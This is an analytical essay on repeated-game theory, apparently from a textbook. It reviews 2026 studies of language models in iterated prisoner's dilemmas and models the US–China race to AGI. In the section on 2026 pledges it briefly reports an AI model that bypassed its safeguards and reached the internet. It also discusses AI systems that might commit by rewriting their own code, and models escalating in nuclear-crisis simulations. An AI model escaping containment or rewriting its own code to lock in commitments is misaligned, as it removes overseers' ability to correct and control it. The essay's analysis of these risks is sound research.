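In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B using the payoffs from the running example. In the prompt, they called the two moves L and R, left out the usual story about prisoners, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

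At this stage, Pal and colleagues asked each model for its first move and for its reply to each of the four possible results of the previous round, rather than having it play whole games. They asked each question 50 times and used the answers to work out the model's strategy, which let them calculate how it would do against any opponent.

When the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", four models always cooperated in round one, and Gemini did so 41 times out of 50. All five kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o's answers amounted to grim trigger, while Claude defected after being exploited but cooperated again after a round of mutual defection.

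Pal and colleagues then added a sentence stating the hazard, set at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They expected a higher hazard to make the models less tolerant of defection, and perhaps to stop them from cooperating at all.

| Model | Change as the hazard rises | Can its strategy sustain cooperation in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperates less in round one and after mutual cooperation | No |
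| GPT-4o | Uneven changes after mutual defection | Yes, except at 50% |
| GPT-5 | Cooperates less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | Yes |

Only Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the predicted direction, and neither produced an equilibrium strategy. Llama ignored the hazard but always used grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all four hazards. With these payoffs, the cooperation threshold, δ*, is 0.5, and a 50% hazard gives a continuation probability of exactly 0.5. The experiment therefore never tested a hazard at which steady cooperation is impossible.

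Claude's failure to adjust leaves it open to exploitation. An opponent can defect, defect again while Claude retaliates, and repeat the pattern once Claude returns to cooperating. The opponent then earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first. At a hazard of 1%, the opponent can expect about 301 points instead of 300, a negligible gain. At 50%, it can expect 7.3 instead of 6.

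The models responded more consistently to payoffs. In another series, players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and x each for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator got 0 and a lone defector got 10 + x. This makes δ* equal to x/10, so cooperation gets harder to sustain as x rises from 0 to 10. GPT-5 forgave defections when x was low and defected almost constantly when it was very high. Gemini and GPT-4o switched to versions of grim trigger, and Llama became less willing to cooperate after mutual defection, though not steadily. Claude kept the same strategy until x reached 10, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection earn the same.

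### Exactly ten rounds

Pal and colleagues also had the models play ten-round games in all 15 possible pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in the tenth round, in all its games, while the other four models still cooperated throughout.

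None of the models followed backward induction beyond its first step, which is to defect in the last round, and four cooperated even then. Only about one in ten of Dal Bó's human participants cooperated in a known last round. The models cooperated so fully in the first nine rounds, even with a known end, that this experiment cannot show whether an uncertain end increases cooperation.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did find an endgame effect in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They ran 1,800 games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and always told the models that there would be ten rounds. In most conditions, the models defected more in rounds nine and ten than before. Both experiments used GPT-4o, so the prompts may account for some of the difference in results. Huynh and colleagues' prompts presented the payoffs as penalties and gave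 each player a cooperative or selfish personality. The study did not include games with an unknown end.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their original prompt, which already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o then defected almost always. For Claude this was a complete change of strategy, whereas a fiftyfold increase in the hazard had made no difference. Constant defection is a poor way to maximise points in a long game if the partner reciprocates.

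### A hazard too high for cooperation

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with the same payoffs and a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. A 75% chance rules out steady cooperation, because players can expect only a third of a further round on average, and cooperation needs at least one.

Each of these tournaments started with two copies each of two language models and ten programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, making 24 players in all. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and the strategies that scored best then gained copies at the expense of the others. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the hazard and the history of the match, told them to maximise their total score, and asked them to explain their reasoning before each move.

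| Cooperation rate | 10% hazard | 25% hazard | 75% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Google's Gemini models adjusted as theory predicts, but OpenAI's did not. In the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

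GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were likely to end sooner, but part of the increase probably comes from the shorter matches rather than greater trust. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, most matches end after one round, so most moves are opening moves. In longer matches, GPT-4o mini often had to respond to a defection, and it cooperated less than a quarter of the time after being exploited. It still opened with cooperation at 75%, which was a mistake.

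The explanations the models gave suggest why their behavior differed. Payne and Alloui-Cros used two other language models to label whether each of about 3,200 sampled explanations referred to the horizon, and the labels matched 84% of the time. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and cooperated in one of those 146 cases. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 3 of 10 and cooperated in all 10. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance of the game ending, then wrote that cooperating "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds."

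Gemini took the hazard into account but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it. At 25%, it cooperated 63% of the time when its explanation mentioned the horizon and 82% when it did not, though these figures combine the two versions of the model. In one match, Gemini cited the 25% hazard as a reason to put short-term points first and defected against a generous version of tit-for-tat. But cooperation holds easily in the die game, which has the same hazard and payoffs. Even if that opponent was about to retaliate, returning to cooperation was worth about 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 for defecting for the rest of the match. Gemini couldn't be sure what kind of opponent it faced, but a player who took the hazard seriously would have had reason to find out.

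Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' stated reasoning helps produce their decisions. Their evidence shows only that the two are correlated, and a model may write a plausible explanation for a move it would have made anyway. They also ran each tournament once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What did the models know about the end?

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an error of this kind in the first version of their paper. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 15 rounds each, in which they could also exchange promises. The first version compared the results with backward induction, so sustained cooperation looked like a departure from equilibrium. But the prompts had given only the current round number and no information about the end, so backward induction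 did not apply.

The audit also found that an apparent decline in cooperation, which could have been mistaken for an endgame effect, came largely from a software fault. Because reply length was limited, some models used up their allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded each empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76%. With the empty replies removed, it was about 95% in the first two rounds and still 90% in the last five.

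*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) has a different problem. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played 200 guaranteed rounds, after which each further round had a 75% chance of being played. Kang scored their play in rounds 190 to 200, before the game could end at random. As in Normann and Wallace's experiment with people, players who look only a few rounds ahead would not foresee a random ending during most of those rounds.

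Kang also describes matched games with a fixed end, which would be the right comparison, but the results section reports only the games with a random end. The random prisoner's dilemma lasts 203 rounds on average, while an appendix suggests that the fixed version lasts two. The games would then differ in length as well as in how they end, a problem that Dal Bó's design avoided.

The experiment is more informative about how far ahead a player has to look. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its partner to use it. Kang then compared three ways of choosing a move, with 20 games for each:

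- The model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off.
- The model predicted the partner's next move and then chose its own.
- The model guessed the partner's whole strategy, and a program simulated the rest of the game to find the best response.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first two methods never produced mutual cooperation in the scored rounds, while the third produced it 99.5% of the time. A player who considers only the next move will defect. The results show that the readiness to cooperate in Pal and colleagues' experiment is not common to all models and prompts. But the program chose the moves in the third method, so its success does not show that Qwen can weigh a long future by itself.

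### Recall, stated odds and points

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games in social science, so a model may be repeating what its training text says about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros doubt that this explains much, because their models faced unfamiliar opponents and several hazards. Although recalling a particular game would not have helped, the models could have used the general lesson that cooperation needs a long future. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had presumably both seen that lesson in training, but only Gemini acted on it at a 75% hazard.

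Some of the models can do more than name a famous strategy. Pal and colleagues gave them a less familiar task, asking for strategies that respond to the previous two rounds instead of only the previous one. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but Gemini and Llama did not.

When the prompt states the chance that the game will end after each round, it tests only whether a model uses that number. In practice, the model would have to estimate the chance itself or recognise a last round that nobody has announced, which is much harder. The hidden 15-round games come closest to an unknown horizon. Cooperation in those games stayed almost level from round nine onwards, and the models showed no sign of having begun to guess, as some people do, that the end was near.

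The models also go out of date quickly. Of the models in the audit, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o mini, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in March 2026. GPT-5 was the newest of Pal and colleagues' five models and the only one to defect in a known last round. More capable models may reason further back from a known end and cooperate less before it, but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

Points in a game are not real stakes either. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither δ* nor the argument from backward induction. But Huynh and colleagues found that all three models cooperated more when penalties were normal or ten times as large than when they were a tenth of the size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral Large's barely changed. Huynh and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training and to human habits of reasoning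 in the training text. Since the models had nothing to lose in any condition, they were responding to the size of the numbers.

The models were less restrained in simulated crises, where the described stakes were much higher. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne put language models through simulated nuclear crises in which they could threaten or use force at many levels. Claude dominated the open-ended scenarios because it was willing to escalate to much higher levels before its opponents did. GPT-5.2 kept losing these scenarios because it held back, which gave its opponents the advantage.

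An open-ended future therefore did not keep Claude restrained when escalating first brought an advantage. This fits the models of conflict in which a lasting gain makes a longer future more dangerous. But Claude and GPT-5.2 were compared in the same kind of scenario, so the difference between them cannot show how much the open end contributed. The models playing leaders also had no country to lose, and a model that escalates in a simulation might not do so with real weapons.

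## Would uncertainty about advanced AI keep rivals restrained?

The stakes are far higher for real rivals than in a crisis simulated with language models. The United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems, deal with one another repeatedly without knowing whether any one encounter will be decisive. The most likely decisive encounter is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people now do in economic and military work. If the first to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, the others might never be able to punish that rival for cheating beforehand.

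### Racing to make the first threat

Rivals can use the time before a decisive encounter to prepare threats. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, and if both commit before noticing what the other has done, they crash. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The winner is the agent whose commitment the other learns about before making its own, regardless of which agent committed earlier by the clock.

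He worries that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race. Two systems might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight. Both would have done better to think longer before committing, but an agent that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed.

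Reputation can deter threats of this kind while the parties expect further dealings. Suppose a victim loses 1 point by meeting a demand and 5 by refusing, because the bully then carries out the threat. The bully will repeat the demand in every later round unless the victim refuses. Refusing is better if the victim expects at least four further rounds, which requires a δ of at least 0.8.

Kokotajlo accepts that reputation is enough in most ordinary situations, but not when the stakes are very high or reputation counts for little. Suppose the victim loses 100 points by giving in to the present demand and 500 if punished for refusing, and any later demands are ordinary. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the victim expects at least 400 more rounds. An uncertain end therefore protects people much better against small threats than against a decisive one.

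He also suggests that reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. An AI system could make a lasting commitment by changing its own code, might be hard to retaliate against, and might doubt that other powerful agents exist to exploit its weakness. He says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as an indefinite game between two countries. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The game ends when AGI arrives, which happens at random.

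The values in the last column are invented to show how the model works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round | – |
| A | Payoff to the country that builds AGI first | 100 or 1,000 |
| B | Payoff to the other country | 20 |
| x | Chance that a country at the baseline pace is first if AGI arrives while its rival accelerates | 0.4 |
| c | Cost to each country if AGI arrives in a round in which either accelerates | 2 |
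| C | Return to each in a round without AGI if both keep the baseline pace | 3 |
| D | The same if both accelerate | 2 |
| E | The same for a country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates | 1 |
| F | The same for a country that accelerates while its rival does not | 4 |

Here p is the continuation probability, so the hazard is h = 1 − p. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.

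Suppose they use grim trigger, so that both keep the baseline pace until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Restraint is worth

(A + B)/2 + [p/(1 − p)]C

to each country. A country that accelerates now expects

(A + B)/2 + [p/(1 − p)]D − c + p(F − D) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The term (A + B)/2 cancels, so restraint holds when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

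The left-hand side is the value of restraint. The countries avoid the cost c and earn an extra C − D in each round before AGI arrives, and they expect p/(1 − p) such rounds. The right-hand side is the gain from a one-round head start. The country that accelerated is more likely to be first if AGI arrives in that round, and if AGI does not arrive, the country has still earned more than it will once its rival accelerates too. E does not appear in the condition, but because E is lower than D, a country whose rival accelerates should do the same.

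When A is 100, the condition becomes

2 + p/(1 − p) > 8(1 − p) + 2p,

which holds if p is above about 0.67. When A is 1,000, p must be above about 0.90. The countries must then expect about nine rounds without AGI, compared with two for the smaller prize.

All this restraint depends on reputation. If the countries couldn't respond to each other's past choices, each would accelerate whatever the value of p, because acceleration brings more both before AGI arrives (4 points instead of 3) and when it does.

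### Why a bigger prize makes restraint harder

In the die game, raising the stakes of an unrecognised last round did not weaken cooperation, because the benefits of cooperating grew as fast as the temptation to defect. In the race to AGI, higher stakes increase only the temptation, because only one country can be first. Two countries each have an even chance of winning the prize whether both show restraint or both accelerate, so mutual restraint doesn't improve either country's odds. It does give them safety and better returns in the meantime, but neither benefit depends on the size of the prize, A.

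| Prize for being first (A) | Highest hazard at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% |

When the prize is already large, making it a hundred times bigger cuts the tolerable hazard only to about a tenth. The hazard falls by less than the prize grows because a lower hazard both reduces the chance that a one-round head start decides the race and lengthens the period over which rivals benefit from restraint.

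These figures apply if a more valuable AGI is no more dangerous. If the cost c also rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, the tolerable hazard with a prize of 1,000 is 22% instead of 9.7%. Abraham and colleagues list the possible link between rewards and risks among the limitations of their model.

### Does racing bring AGI closer?

In the model, p is the same whether countries accelerate or take care, so AGI arrives no sooner, on average, when both accelerate than when both take care. Acceleration affects only who gets there first and how dangerous the result is. This is a strange assumption about a race. Abraham and colleagues suggest letting p change over time as knowledge accumulates, but p should also depend on what the countries do.

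Suppose A is 1,000 and the hazard is 9% while both countries hold back. If acceleration leaves the hazard unchanged, restraint holds narrowly, with 12.1 points on the left-hand side of the condition and 10.6 on the right. If the hazard rises to 18% whenever either country accelerates, restraint holds by a wider margin, with 23.2 points on the left and 19.3 on the right. If it rises to 30%, restraint fails, with 27.7 points on the left and 30.8 on the right.

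A moderate increase helps because the countries gain something in every round before AGI arrives, and acceleration leaves fewer of those rounds. But a large increase makes it much more likely that a head start will decide the race before the rival can respond. The helpful effect also depends on the assumption that the countries value a distant prize as much as an immediate one. A government eager for AGI's medical or military benefits would be less troubled by an early arrival.

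If the rivals' pace affects the hazard, they partly determine their own horizon. Mutual restraint then lengthens the future that gives them a reason to cooperate. Racing may shorten that future permanently, because rivals who later agree to slow down cannot undo the progress they have made. With a prize of 1,000, for example, an agreement that would have held at the start would no longer hold if two years of racing raised the baseline hazard from 7% to 15%.

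### Turning forecasts into hazards

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. They usually give a median, the date by which they think there is an even chance that it will have happened. If the hazard is constant, a median of M years implies a yearly hazard of

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/M).

The next table applies this to the RAND model with the example payoffs. It assumes that a round lasts a year, so a rival takes a year to notice acceleration and respond.

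| Median forecast | Yearly hazard | Largest prize (A) at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | about 120 |
| 5 years | 13% | about 560 |
| 10 years | 7% | about 2,100 |
| 24 years | 3% | about 12,000 |

The last column shows how sensitive restraint is to the forecast. It does not show which forecasts are compatible with restraint, because nobody can measure the real payoffs. If a surprising new AI system moved everyone's median forecast from ten years to five, the hazard would nearly double and the largest tolerable prize would fall by almost three-quarters. An agreement could then collapse even though neither side had broken it or learned when the decisive encounter would come.

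A median also doesn't show how the hazard changes over time. Suppose forecasters are sure that AGI will not arrive for seven years and think it equally likely to arrive in each of the next six. The median is ten years, as in the third row of the table, but the hazard is zero for the first seven years, then rises from 17% in year eight to 50% in year twelve and 100% in year thirteen. With a prize of 1,000, neither country would hold back in the final year, and backward induction would then undermine restraint from the start. But even a modest chance that AGI never arrives can support restraint between patient rivals, as it did for players whose game might never end.

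### When rivals disagree or cannot see each other

Two governments may draw different forecasts from the same evidence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Each side also knows more about its own progress than about its rival's.

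If forecasts differ, the shorter one can be enough to end restraint. Suppose A is 1,000 and one country expects AGI in about five years, while the other expects it in 24. The first puts the hazard at 13%, above the 9.7% that restraint can tolerate, so it accelerates. The second would be willing to hold back, but has no reason to if it knows what the first believes. Assuring the first country of its rival's peaceful intentions would not help, because it is reacting to its own forecast. Since each country would like its rival to relax, neither can easily trust the other's assurances that AGI is a long way off.

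Slow detection adds to the difficulty. Suppose a rival takes k years to notice acceleration and respond. Let s = 1 − pᵏ be the chance that AGI arrives in that time. The condition for restraint becomes

c + [p/(1 − p)][(C − D) − s(F − D)] > s(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The table shows the longest response time, in whole years, at which restraint still holds.

| Median forecast | A = 100 | A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
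| 2 years | 1 year | None |
| 5 years | 3 years | None |
| 10 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| 24 years | 22 years | 8 years |

With a prize of 1,000 and a five-year median, a one-year delay is too long because the rival would have to respond within about seven months. With a two-year median, it would have less than two months.

Abraham and colleagues make the same point without numbers, arguing that cooperation needs reliable ways to share information and verify commitments, since a country cannot punish a breach it has not detected. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals recognised a shared danger and held back. However, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention, which had no inspections. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a new data centre, but not whether AI researchers have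 stopped working on safety.

### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Some people who favour an agreement argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody should want to win a race that is likely to end in disaster. The RAND model allows for this. If AGI arrives in the present round, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but loses c. If c is larger, a restrained country has no reason to accelerate even in a round it knows to be the last, so neither reputation nor an uncertain end is needed to deter it.

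With the example payoffs, c must be above 8 when A is 100 and above 98 when A is 1,000. In the second case, each country has to believe that it would lose about a tenth of what AGI is worth to the winner by rushing.

A similar calculation applies if the alternative to building AGI is not to build it at all. Suppose that a country building alone gains W if all goes well, and loses L if it loses control of the system, which has probability d. When its rival has stopped, it should stop too if

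dL > (1 − d)W.

If losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the break-even chance of losing control is 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the break-even chance is 1%.

This does not make restraint certain, because two racing countries are still in equilibrium. If a rival is going to accelerate anyway, the danger is there whatever a country does, and by holding back it only reduces its chance of being first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the RAND model's last round, a country should hold back only if the probability that its rival will do so is at least

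(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

When A is 1,000 and c is 150, each rival must be at least 65% confident that the other will show restraint. A shared fear of disaster therefore replaces the problem of temptation with a problem of trust, which inspections can do more to solve.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies stated that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But nobody wants to slow down alone in either kind of game, so we can't infer from this pressure which one the companies and countries are playing. We would need to know what they would do if they were sure their rivals had slowed down.

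Two governments may also be playing different games if one thinks haste is very dangerous and the other thinks the danger is exaggerated. The first would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but the second would be tempted to race even then. An agreement therefore needs enough pressure, reputational or otherwise, to restrain the less worried government, and the more worried one must be able to see that the pressure is sufficient.

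### Can restraint last close to superintelligence?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that arms control would be extremely unstable near the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. If the race is close and a few months' lead could be decisive, a country can break a treaty to get ahead, and a rival that fears this has a reason to break it first. Cold War arms control was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have given either a decisive advantage.

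In the RAND model, this view corresponds to a large prize and an x close to zero, meaning that a country that holds back has almost no chance against one that sprints. With a prize of 1,000, lowering x to zero reduces the tolerable hazard from 9.7% to 4.4%. If sprinting barely helped and x were 0.49, the tolerable hazard would be 30%. How easily a country can break out of an agreement may therefore matter as much as when AGI arrives.

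In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to fear a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of sabotage can prevent one, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that raced towards a monopoly on superintelligence could expect others to disrupt its training runs or destroy its data centres. In repeated-game terms, sabotage would be a punishment that comes before the decisive round rather than after it.

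Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear threshold at which to attack. Each side would search the other's projects for signs that the critical moment had come, and would run a high risk of misreading them. The formula for tolerable suspicion implies the same danger, because a player with enough at stake should act even on a small chance that this round is the decisive one.

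He proposes instead that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would support these commitments with greater openness, better intelligence, and defences that let each country absorb an attack and retaliate. He wants the United States to keep investing in AI rather than pause, so that it does not fall decisively behind, and he accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone.

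His case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, and will often take years to produce a practical advantage. If so, no single step is decisive, and rivals always have later dealings to protect. He admits that one profound threshold along the way could change everything, and that perceptions matter as much as the facts.

Aschenbrenner and Mazarr thus disagree mainly about whether a decisive encounter will happen, and much less about when. Gradual progress would make sudden breaches less tempting, but it could also let one side build a decisive lead before anyone realised that the last chance to respond had passed.

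In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful than Abraham and colleagues about repeated play. He starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry more unstable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

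The two papers differ in what they count as defection. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that accelerates leaves its rival just as able to respond in the next round. Sabotage, the defection in the other paper, may weaken the rival for longer. A longer future can then make conflict more attractive, as it did in the territory game. Both papers find that a serious shared danger makes cooperation easier, but governments have to believe in the danger, and an uncertain date does not by itself convince them.

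Other strategists put less weight on restraint. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. Their emphasis on resilience could still make restraint easier, because a country that can cope with coming second has less reason to cheat. In the RAND model, raising the payoff for coming second from 20 to 500, with a prize of 1,000, increases the tolerable hazard from 9.7% to about 13%. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps contends that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

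### The pledges and talks of 2026

Some developers slowed down in 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented these steps as experiments and said that self-regulation was not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If the median forecast for AGI is five years, the chance that it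 arrives in any given six weeks is only about 1.6%, so a company could accept such a delay whether or not it cared about its reputation with rivals. The companies had other reasons for caution, including safety incidents, possible regulation and, in Anthropic's case, new shareholders. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and that its smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

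The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these commitments limits the pace of development. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology at a summit on the day he met Xi. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require comparing rivals who differed only in how soon they expected a decisive encounter, but several things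 changed together in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives much faster progress as one reason for slowing down. In the RAND model, a closer AGI weakens restraint and a more dangerous one strengthens it, so we cannot tell from the pledges and talks how much beliefs about AGI's closeness or its danger influenced what the rivals did.
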